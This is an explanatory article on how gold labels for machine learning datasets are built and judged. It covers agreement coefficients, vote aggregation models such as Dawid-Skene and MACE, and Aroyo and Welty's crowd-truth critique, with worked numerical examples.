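# Crowd truth and the myths of human annotation: what the data-quality literature says about gold labels

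## What a gold label is and how agreement is measured

Data annotation means attaching labels to texts, images or chatbot answers so that a machine learning system can learn from them, or so that its developers can measure how well it performs. Each thing labelled is an item, and whoever labels it is an annotator, meaning a person unless the text says otherwise. Most projects store a single label per item as the correct one, called the gold label. A whole set of gold labels is called a gold standard or ground truth, which *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the assumed correct labels used to train and evaluate models".

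Researchers have long disputed the assumption that each item has one correct label. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that interpretation tasks have no single correct label, and they traced most of the seven "myths" of annotation they listed to the belief that one exists.

### One sentence, from codebook to test score

The item comes from SNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs that researchers use to train and test systems on inference. The annotator reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement follows. Here the context describes a sunrise in which "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Perhaps the statement follows, since someone under an open parachute is presumably coming down safely. But "falling to safety" suggests an emergency, and there is none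 in the context.

Annotators work from a codebook, the instructions and definitions they must apply. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) later had this item relabelled for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They gave annotators three options: the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Annotators who felt uncertain were to pick the best category anyway, so the label doesn't record how certain they were.

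*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes the recommended routine, in which a team tests its codebook in a pilot, then labels the data in batches and checks each batch. If the quality is too low, the team retrains the annotators or rewrites the codebook, and it settles the final labels only when a batch passes. Among 591 publications that introduced text datasets, Klie and colleagues found that few mentioned pilots, training or repeated rounds, though some projects may have taken these steps without reporting them.

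SNLI has five labels for the parachute item, with three annotators choosing entailment and two choosing neutral. Collecting more than one label for the same item is called redundancy, and many projects limit it because it costs money. Aroyo and Welty say that often more than 90% of items are seen by only one annotator. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a study of 593 language-processing systems, used more redundancy than that. One annotator coded every system, and a second independently coded 179 of them from the same codebook. The team computed agreement before going back to the evidence to resolve the differences. Only one annotator coded the other 414 systems, so the agreement score applies to them only by extrapolation.

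The next step is aggregation, which uses a rule to turn several labels for an item into one. By majority vote, the parachute item became "entailment". Klie and colleagues found that majority voting was the usual rule. Only three datasets in their survey reported using a statistical model to estimate the most likely label from all the votes. SNLI's files preserve the five votes, but according to Nie and colleagues, all earlier studies took the majority label as the truth, which gives a 3–2 item the same weight as a 5–0 item.

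Gold labels have two main uses. In training, the developer adjusts a model so that its predictions move closer to the labels. In scoring, the developer counts how often the model's answers match the labels on items held back from training. The parachute item was held back, so a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong. Errors in the labels therefore cause errors in the scores. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.1% of the test items in CoNLL-2003, a standard test of finding names in text, have a wrong label, which means a flawless system would lose about six points on it.

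Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for the parachute item, and the annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, which suggests that "neutral" was not a mistake. These shares make up the item's label distribution, and a model trained on them instead of a single answer is trained on a soft label. Another SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement "A woman is listening to music." The original five annotators again voted 3–2 for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral.

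Carelessness is a poor explanation for these results. Nie and colleagues turned away anyone who missed any of five easy items at the start, mixed more easy items into the work, and blocked annotators whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. The two items are not typical of SNLI, however, because the researchers relabelled only pairs on which the first five annotators had split 3–2. The majority label changed for 25% of those 1,514 pairs, which is about 4% of the full development set.

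An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as inattention or a misread instruction. Human label variation is disagreement among careful annotators that arises because more than one label is defensible. The parachute item looks like variation. The headphones item is harder to classify because the three people who first chose entailment may have been careless, or may have made the everyday guess that headphones mean music.

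### Observed agreement, kappa and alpha

Projects judge the quality of their labels mainly by inter-annotator agreement, that is, by how often annotators give the same label. The simplest version is observed agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match:

$$A_o = \frac{\text{items with matching labels}}{\text{all items}}$$

With more than two annotators, the usual measure of agreement is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. Five annotators form ten pairs. On a 3–2 split, three pairs match on the majority label and one on the minority label, so agreement is 0.4. The parachute and headphones items both score 0.4 on the original five votes, even though the hundred new labels show that readers were evenly divided on the parachute item (0.49) and nearly unanimous on the headphones item (0.87).

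Observed agreement also overstates the reliability of annotators who guess. Two people who choose between yes and no by tossing coins will match on half the items on average, and with three equally likely options they will match on a third. Chance agreement is higher still when one label dominates. In an example from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), two annotators who each randomly label 95% of utterances as statements will agree 90.5% of the time.

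Cohen's kappa removes this share. It compares the agreement that two annotators achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of items to which annotator 1 gave label $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for annotator 2. Their product is the chance that both would give an item label $k$ if each assigned labels independently and at random, in their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

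Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement among labels for the same item. $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect between two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels, whoever gave them. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to a short formula for two annotators who both answer yes or no on every item:

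$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{s}{n_{\text{yes}}\,n_{\text{no}}}$$

In this version, $s$ is the number of items on which the two annotators disagree, $n$ is the total number of labels (two per item), and $n_{\text{yes}}$ and $n_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers of yes and no labels. In Krippendorff's example, two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

Alpha calculates chance agreement from all annotators' labels pooled together, while kappa uses each annotator's own label distribution. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling for judging whether a procedure would work with other annotators, though they say the difference is small in practice. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For one table of ratings from 1 to 5, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when he treats the numbers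 as category names, but 0.849 when he treats them as points on an evenly spaced scale.

### Why 90% agreement can mean 0.80 or 0.44

Suppose two annotators answer yes or no on 100 items and match on 90 of them. The batch may be balanced, with yes and no equally common, or skewed, with yes rare.

| | Balanced batch | Skewed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both answer no | 45 | 85 |
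| Split, five each way | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

In the balanced batch, each annotator says yes to 50 items, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the skewed batch, each says yes to 10 items, so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

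Both batches contain ten disagreements, but in the skewed batch they affect a much larger share of the yes labels. Of the items one annotator marked yes, the other confirmed 45 of 50 in the balanced batch and 5 of 10 in the skewed batch. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one label and the disagreements are both rare, kappa comes close to this confirmation rate. The 85 items that both annotators marked no add little to kappa, since two annotators who hardly looked at the items would have agreed on most of them anyway.

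In real projects, agreement coefficients regularly diverge when one label is rare. In the annotation for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to the criterion "Complete" in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for this criterion was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846. A reader's impression of the agreement would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

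Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure, which some consider a defect of kappa. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that on skewed data only the rare category tests this. They concede that most of the labels may still be correct. Their argument is persuasive when the project is looking for the rare label. If the ten yeses marked threats in a batch of messages, a team would want to know that when one annotator marked a threat, the other agreed only half the time.

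Researchers agree less on what counts as a good score than on how to calculate one. Computational linguists borrowed a rule from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Under this rule, a score above 0.8 is good, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports tentative conclusions. The rule came from Krippendorff's work, but he later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". On a common medical scale, the skewed batch's 0.44 would count as "moderate", while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". A kappa value is hard to interpret without the label frequencies and the purpose of the data.

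### Reliable labels and valid labels

High agreement is evidence that the annotation procedure is reliable, meaning that other annotators with the same codebook would probably produce much the same labels. Labels are valid if they capture what the project set out to record. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity but warn that it does not guarantee it, since two people may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

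If the codebook gained a rule that anyone beneath an open parachute counts as falling to safety, annotators who followed it would all label the parachute item "entailment", and agreement on such items would rise to 1. The labels would be repeatable, but they would be no better as a record of what readers infer from the sentence, because without the rule, half of the hundred annotators did not infer safety.

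Agreement is not even evidence of reliability unless the annotators worked independently. Annotators who confer, or who vote after a discussion, will agree more even if the codebook is no clearer. Labels suggested by a model can also make annotators less independent, even if they never confer. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers and describe a shift from writing labels to checking labels proposed by a model. They report that workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. When two annotators accept the same suggestion, kappa cannot distinguish their agreement from agreement reached independently.

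The same limit applies to an LLM annotator, a large language model that receives the codebook and labels items in place of a person. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds such a model to a pool of human annotators and computes alpha for the mixed group to test whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. A good result would make the model a fair substitute for those people, but it would also repeat any mistake they all make.

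Low agreement is even harder to interpret. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that it can come from vague instructions or insufficient training, or from real ambiguity in the material. Kappa and alpha count an accidental click and a considered alternative reading in the same way. They measure how much annotators differ but don't explain why. The dispute over gold labels begins with whether there is a fact about who is right when annotators differ.

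The literature contains four competing views of what a gold label is. The first is that every item has a true label, that disagreement is noise hiding it, and that enough votes and a good statistical model will recover it. Aroyo and Welty's crowd truth replaces the single label with the pattern of labels that many annotators give an item. A third view is that truth depends on the codebook, so annotators can be right or wrong only as far as the instructions settle the case. The most recent view is that a capable language model with a good codebook can take over the labelling from people, and that its labels should be judged by how well they serve their intended purpose.

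## The view that each item has one true label hidden by noise

A project can get accurate labels from inaccurate annotators, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If each item has one correct label, the mistakes scatter while the correct answers agree, so with enough annotators, the correct label should get the most votes. This is the best argument for storing a single gold label.

### How voting removes errors, and when it adds them

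Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

For any odd number $n$ of annotators who are each right with probability $p$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

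If an item has two possible labels and each annotator independently picks the true one with probability $p = 0.7$, a majority vote is correct with probability 0.837 for five annotators and 0.922 for eleven. As long as $p$ is above 0.5, this probability approaches 1 as the number of votes grows, although a project may do better to spend the money on labeling more items.

When $p$ is below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy. If a sentence is misleading and only 30% of annotators read it correctly, a randomly chosen annotator has a 0.3 chance of being right, but the majority vote of eleven annotators has only a 0.078 chance. Real datasets contain both items that most annotators get right and items that most get wrong. The last column of the table assumes that annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest.

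| Votes per item | 70% right on every item | 30% right on every item | Mixed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.216 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.163 | 0.786 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0.806 |

Annotators in the mixed case are right 70% of the time on average, so checking their overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Collecting more votes does not help, because accuracy settles at 0.80, the share of items on which most people are right. The remaining errors are hard to spot, since a 70–30 split for the wrong answer looks much like an 80–20 split for the right one.

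### Ten strangers against one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether untrained people are accurate enough for voting to work. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to collect ten non-expert labels for each item in five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

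| Task | Items | Ten non-experts combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate emotions in headlines | 100 headlines, seven ratings each | Correlation with experts 0.694 | One expert: 0.603 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 pairs | Correlation with earlier ratings 0.952 | Earlier ten-person study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 pairs | Accuracy 0.897 | Experts agreed on 91% and 96% of items in two subsets |
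| Decide which of two events came first | 462 pairs | Accuracy 0.94 | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose the sense of "president" | 177 passages | Accuracy 0.994 | Best automatic system: 0.98 |

On the headlines, it took four non-experts on average to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise needed nine, and ten were not enough for fear. Snow and colleagues also trained a simple emotion-rating program on the labels. For five of the seven ratings, the program did better when trained on one set of non-expert labels than on one expert's labels. They suggest that any single annotator has a strong bias, and that a set of labels from several workers dilutes it.

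The single miss on "president" is the best example in support of this view. The passage began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and the expert gold label gave the sense as the head of a company. Nine of the ten non-experts correctly disagreed, so voting recovered a true label that the expert had got wrong.

The event-order result of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it appears. Snow and colleagues kept only verb pairs that the original annotators had marked as strictly before or strictly after. On the full task, with fourteen possible relations, experts had agreed only 77% of the time. The simplified version probably left out many of the pairs that may not have a single right answer.

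Majority voting also counts a careful worker's vote the same as a careless one's. To correct for this, Snow and colleagues weighted each worker's vote by accuracy, which they measured against a small set of expert labels. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy $a$ gets a vote of weight $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. One worker who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from that worker counts as evidence for "no". A fuller version of this correction added 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on average for the sentence pairs and 3.4 for event order. However, the correction requires some gold labels at the start, which many projects don't have.

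### Estimating the labels and the annotators together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that needs no gold labels. It deals with patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the patient's "true" response. It would be easy to calculate the doctors' error rates if the true responses were known, or to weight the doctors' answers and infer the true responses if the error rates were known. The method estimates both by alternating between these two calculations.

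In their model, each item $i$ has one true label, which is latent, or unobserved. The true label is $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the share of all items in that category. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible true label, whose entry $\theta_j(l \mid k)$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. A perfect annotator's matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

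The algorithm begins with a guess at each item's true label, usually the vote shares, and then repeats two steps. The maximisation step treats the current guesses as partial counts and uses them to re-estimate the category shares and the confusion matrices:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(k), \qquad \theta_j(l \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

Here $p_i(k)$ is the current probability that item $i$ truly has label $k$, $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave it, and $N$ is the number of items. The sums for $\theta_j$ run over the items that annotator $j$ labelled. The expectation step then uses these estimates to update the probability of each true label:

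$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(y_{ij} \mid k)$$

The two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

A small invented dataset shows how this can overturn a majority. Five annotators answer yes or no on 20 items, ten truly yes and ten truly no. Annotators A and B are always right. C, D and E are careless, and each gets four items in ten wrong. The table shows the ten yes items, on which A and B always answer yes. The ten no items follow the same pattern with the answers reversed. When C, D and E disagree, they take turns being the one who differs from the other two.

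| Items | Answers from C, D and E | Votes, yes–no | P(yes) at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | three yes | 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | two yes, one no | 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | one yes, two no | 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | three no | 2–3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |

Majority vote gets the last item wrong. The algorithm starts from the same votes, with no information about who is careless. The starting probabilities of yes add up to 10 across all 20 items. The items on which A answered yes contribute 7.6, so the first maximisation step estimates A's chance of recognising a true yes as 7.6/10, or 0.76. The estimate for B is the same. C, D and E each have a sum of 6.8, which gives 0.68. Because the items are mirrored, the estimates for recognising a true no are the same.

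The expectation step now compares two explanations of the last item. Either the answer is yes and C, D and E are all wrong, or the answer is no and A and B are both wrong:

$$\text{yes: } 0.5 \times 0.76^2 \times 0.32^3 = 0.00946 \qquad \text{no: } 0.5 \times 0.24^2 \times 0.68^3 = 0.00906$$

Yes is now slightly ahead, with a probability of 0.51. That raises the estimated accuracy of A and B to 0.88 in the next round and lowers that of the other three to 0.66, which raises the probability of yes to 0.89. By the third round, the estimates are 0.98 for A and B and 0.61 for the careless three, close to their real accuracy of 0.60.

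The algorithm gave A and B more weight because they agreed with each other more consistently than the other annotators did. If B had copied A, the labels would be the same, and the algorithm would rate both just as highly.

A full confusion matrix is also more informative than an accuracy score. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, collected labels for the senses of common words. One annotator overused the first sense of "help", and when this annotator chose it, the model often estimated that the true sense was the sixth. A wrong label can therefore be good evidence for a different label. How common each label is also matters. In their worked example, two annotators choose a label that fits a fifth of all items, and a third, more reliable annotator chooses the common one. The model gives the majority's choice a probability of only 0.11, but the same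 formula would give 0.34 if the two labels were equally common.

Three annotators can be enough to estimate each annotator's accuracy from their agreement alone. In the simplest case, with two equally common labels and one accuracy per annotator, the three pairs of annotators give three rates of agreement, which suffice to solve for the three unknown accuracies. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) extends the result to separate error rates for each label, provided that the annotators are informative and their errors are independent. According to the paper, the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

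Another weakness is that the model fits the data just as well if "yes" and "no" are swapped among the true labels and every careful annotator is treated as someone who always answers wrongly. The algorithm starts from the vote shares, which steer it towards the version in which most annotators are mostly right, so the method still depends on the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter write that with too many adversarial annotators the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". A few trusted labels help with this, and *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, fixed the true labels of a gold subset and used it to set each annotator's initial confusion matrix.

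### Difficult items and spammers

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced for labelling images, adds a difficulty for each item:

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}$$

The annotator's ability is $\alpha_j$, and $\beta_i$ is positive and larger for easier items. An annotator with $\alpha_j = 2$ is right 98% of the time when $\beta_i = 2$ but only 55% when $\beta_i = 0.1$.

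Item difficulty matters because easy items are little help in telling good annotators from bad ones. In one simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, both good and bad annotators were right on every easy image, while on hard images the good ones were right 95% of the time and the bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. In a test on 160 real photographs, where annotators had to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles, GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78.12% of the images and majority vote on 71.88%.

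However, GLAD cannot represent an item that misleads competent people. Because $\beta_i$ is positive, anyone with positive ability is right at least half the time, however hard the item is. The model therefore cannot represent the items that majority voting got wrong in the earlier arithmetic, where 30% of annotators were right, unless only those 30% have positive ability.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) addresses paid annotators who choose bad labels to maximise their earnings. The MACE model assumes that, on each item, an annotator gives the true label with a certain probability, called their credibility. Otherwise they ignore the item and draw a label from their own habitual mix. The model estimates both the credibility and the mix from the labels alone.

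*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a person from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark, among other things, whether a phrase introduces something new to a text or refers back to something already mentioned. One self-confessed spammer answered "new" almost every time, and MACE put this player's credibility at 0.00, compared with 0.92 for an established player. Accuracy would have been a poor guide, because "new" is so common that the typical confessed spammer was still right about 55% of the time. Dawid and Skene's model also neutralises such players, because someone who gives the same answer whatever the truth has a confusion matrix with identical rows, and their vote cancels out of the expectation step.

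Spammers are harder to define when the labels are a matter of judgement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) points out that different definitions flag different annotators, and argues that removing those annotators distorts the label distribution.

How much any of this improves on a simple vote depends on the crowd. Paun and colleagues compared the methods on Phrase Detectives and on three of Snow's tasks, using expert labels as the truth:

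| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses of "president" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Event order | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Phrase Detectives | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The models gained nothing on the first two tasks, which were both small, and nearly every annotator on "president" was good. They gained most in the game, where a few skilled players worked alongside many weak ones. Simulations show a similar pattern. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method beat majority vote by six to seven points when two of twelve simulated annotators were usually wrong, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points without those two. But the simulation drew every vote independently around a true label, which guaranteed the conditions the method needs.

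These methods are still in everyday use. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares a new method against four baselines: majority vote, Dawid and Skene, GLAD and MACE.

### One true label and independent errors

The expectation step multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label, so that one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. Human annotators often violate this condition. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project on finding names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same hard names. Language models that share training data may violate it too. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label even with the correct error rates for every annotator.

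The model's other assumption, which allows no exceptions, is that each item has exactly one true label. Suppose 25 annotators, all with an estimated accuracy of 80%, label an item like the parachute sentence, and 15 choose "entailment" while 10 choose "neutral". If these are the only two options and both are equally common, each vote for entailment multiplies the odds of entailment by 4 and each vote for neutral divides them by 4. Five votes remain after cancelling, so the odds are $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, and the model gives entailment a probability of 0.999. The output therefore shows almost none of the disagreement, although two-fifths of the annotators chose "neutral".

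The next maximisation step adds 0.999 of an error to the record of each of the ten people who chose "neutral". If they read similar sentences the same way throughout the dataset, their errors accumulate and their votes lose weight on other items. A small group with a consistent reading can also outweigh the majority, as A and B did, and the majority's reading is then counted as error. Either way, the model treats a defensible reading as a mistake. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) adds the practical objection that the procedure collapses the label distribution needed for training on soft labels.

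In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of truth affects the error count. They used 500 sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled with written explanations. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether the labels and explanations made sense, including their own. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. The odds fell to 0.68 times those of other items when they counted only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected. The ninefold figure is partly circular because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations. The reversal is still hard to explain if minority labels on ambiguous items are mostly slips.

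The simplest defense of the single true label is that many tasks do have one. The Egyptian president is a head of state, no matter how many readers think otherwise. Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on computer-drawn figures whose categories were known by construction, and it beat majority vote at every number of labels they tried, from two to eight per image. Minority readings of such data are errors, so a method that preserves them keeps noise in the labels.

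A second answer is that labels can be reliable even when agreement is low. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per sentence on about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words. Trained annotators had scored an alpha below 0.50 on 20 of these words. Yet for 42 of the 45, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to at least 80% of its labels, and each label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 from trained annotators. Because every label comes with a probability, users can drop the uncertain ones, and Paun and colleagues found that doing so raised accuracy. This works for items with little evidence. It would not remove the parachute item's label, which has a probability of 0.999, because the model assumes that each item has exactly one true label.

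Both sides could cite one case from the same word-sense data. For the verb "meet", trained annotators often chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need" where most of the crowd chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". A later version of the dictionary removed the second sense. A critic can say that the model would have counted one group's choices as errors even though the two senses hardly differed. A defender can reply that the labels were poorly defined, that comparing annotators revealed the problem, and that the solution is a better set of labels.

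Defenders can also test their models without gold labels by hiding some annotations and predicting them from the rest. When Paun and colleagues did this, the models that gave each annotator separate error rates predicted better on most of their datasets than those that did not. This is good evidence that annotators differ in stable ways, but it doesn't establish that the category a model infers is the true one, since stable differences in interpretation would also make labels predictable.

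Chew and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which annotators judge one another's labels. If approval depends mostly on the item, some items are hard for everyone and a single truth is a reasonable model. If it depends mostly on who is judging whom, with some pairs regularly accepting each other's reasoning, the annotators are probably applying different standards. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to show a mixture of both patterns.

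## The crowd truth view: disagreement carries information

Aroyo and Welty first proposed crowd truth in *Crowd Truth* (2013), where they argued that disagreement on certain annotation tasks reflects ambiguity in the items and is useful information. In their 2015 essay they make a much larger claim, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and "most closely related to agreement and consensus". The method they build on this claim is comparatively simple. They keep the whole pattern of people's answers.

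Most of the essay's examples come from medical relation extraction. Annotators read a sentence with two highlighted terms and choose from a list of relations, such as "treats", "causes" and "side effect", ticking every one the sentence expresses between the terms. Developers use the labels to train systems that collect medical facts from published papers.

### The seven myths

The first myth is that each item has one correct interpretation. Aroyo and Welty counter it with a sentence that links gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators labeled the relation "causes" and others "side effect". By definition, a cause is strictly sufficient for its effect, while a side effect is one that a drug may produce. But neither experts nor lay annotators could tell which relation the sentence expressed, and Aroyo and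 Welty conclude that the right label is a matter of opinion.

The second myth is that disagreement is a sign of bad data. Every annotator chose "treats" for the sentence "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus." They split over a sentence about people using DDT to kill the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. Readers can infer that antibiotics treat typhus from the fact that a shortage led people to kill the insects, but the wording doesn't make the relation clear. The split is useful to a developer because it marks the DDT sentence as a poor example of how writers express "treats".

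The third myth is that detailed guidelines help, and it leads many projects to respond to disagreement by adding rules to the codebook. A 2002 codebook for marking relations in text told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in "the nation's capital" in a sentence that describes her leaving it. Aroyo and Welty say that such rules raise agreement without raising quality, because they force annotators to make choices they may not agree with. Rules can also define relations that rarely occur in writing. The medical relation "manifestation" had a very precise definition, but Aroyo and Welty could not find an example of it in medical texts.

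The essay also rejects the beliefs that one annotator per item is enough and that experts give better labels than lay people.

The sixth myth is that all examples are equal. Ordinary scoring penalises a system as heavily for missing "treats" in the DDT sentence as for missing it in the plain one. Aroyo and Welty would give the plain sentence more weight, both in training and in scoring. They use the amount of disagreement between annotators to measure how clearly a sentence expresses a relation, rather than asking annotators to rate its clarity, because they find that individuals use such scales inconsistently.

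The last myth is that labels stay valid once collected. The essay's example is a sentence about Osama bin Laden supporting the mujahideen against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. According to the essay, annotators would have labelled bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. The essay proposes continuing to collect labels over time.

### From votes to vectors

The method turns each worker's answer into a vector with one entry for each listed relation, plus one for "none" (the sentence expresses no relation) and one for "other" (it expresses a relation that is not listed). Each entry is 1 if the worker ticked that option and 0 otherwise. Adding the vectors of everyone who read the sentence gives the sentence vector, which contains the number of votes for each option.

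The main measure is the sentence-relation score, which is the cosine of the angle between the sentence vector and a vector that has a 1 for the relation in question and 0 everywhere else. It reduces to

$$\text{score}(s,r) = \frac{n_{sr}}{\sqrt{\sum_k n_{sk}^2}}$$

where $n_{sr}$ is the number of workers who chose relation $r$ for sentence $s$, and the sum runs over all the options. The score is 1 if every worker chose that relation and nothing else, and 0 if nobody chose it. A sentence's clarity is its highest score.

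Aroyo and Welty print the vectors of twenty sentences. All 13 votes for sentence 735 are for "symptom", so its clarity is 1. Sentence 736 has 12 votes spread over five options, and the square root in the formula is $\sqrt{16+9+4+4+1} = \sqrt{34} = 5.83$.

| Option | Votes for sentence 736 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 4 | 0.69 |
| None | 3 | 0.51 |
| Causes | 2 | 0.34 |
| Symptom | 2 | 0.34 |
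| Associated with | 1 | 0.17 |

The clarity of sentence 736 is therefore 4/√34, or 0.69. The article prints 0.61, which does not follow from its own formula and counts.

A larger problem is that Aroyo and Welty treat the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. "None" and "other" exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but their scores add up to 1.20. The total of about 2 for all five scores is not a problem in itself, since a sentence can express several relations at once. The evenly split parachute item also breaks the limit for exclusive labels, since entailment and neutral would each score about 0.71, although the codebook allowed only one of the two.

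The cosine also exaggerates a lead. In sentence 738, "is a" received 8 of 13 votes, or 62%, but its score is 0.95. Within a sentence, the scores keep the order of the votes, so they can rank the options, but they are a poor substitute for the label distribution.

Relations get scores too. The similarity of two relations is the probability that workers choose one for a sentence given that they chose the other, and a relation is ambiguous if it is very similar to some other relation. A relation's clarity is the highest score it reaches on any sentence. If its clarity is low, writers may never express the relation plainly, and a system has little chance of learning it. The pattern of votes can also expose a bad answer list. In one test on 30 sentences, "other" was the most popular choice, which suggested that the list did not suit the sentences. A project that collected one label per sentence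 could not have distinguished a bad list from a few odd annotators.

### Telling a dissenter from a spammer

A method that values disagreement still has to exclude people who click at random. Aroyo and Welty use two measures for this. One compares a worker's vector with the combined vector of everyone else who read the sentence, again using cosine, then averages the results over all the sentences the worker labelled. Suppose each worker ticked one option. On sentence 736, a worker who chose "other" gets 0.58, and the one who chose "associated with" gets 0. If a fourteenth worker had chosen "causes" for sentence 735, that worker would get 0 and the others nearly 1. A dissenter's score therefore falls further below the majority's on a clear sentence than on an unclear one. The researchers also leave out the least clear sentences before calculating the averages, so that nobody is marked down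 for having been given many of them.

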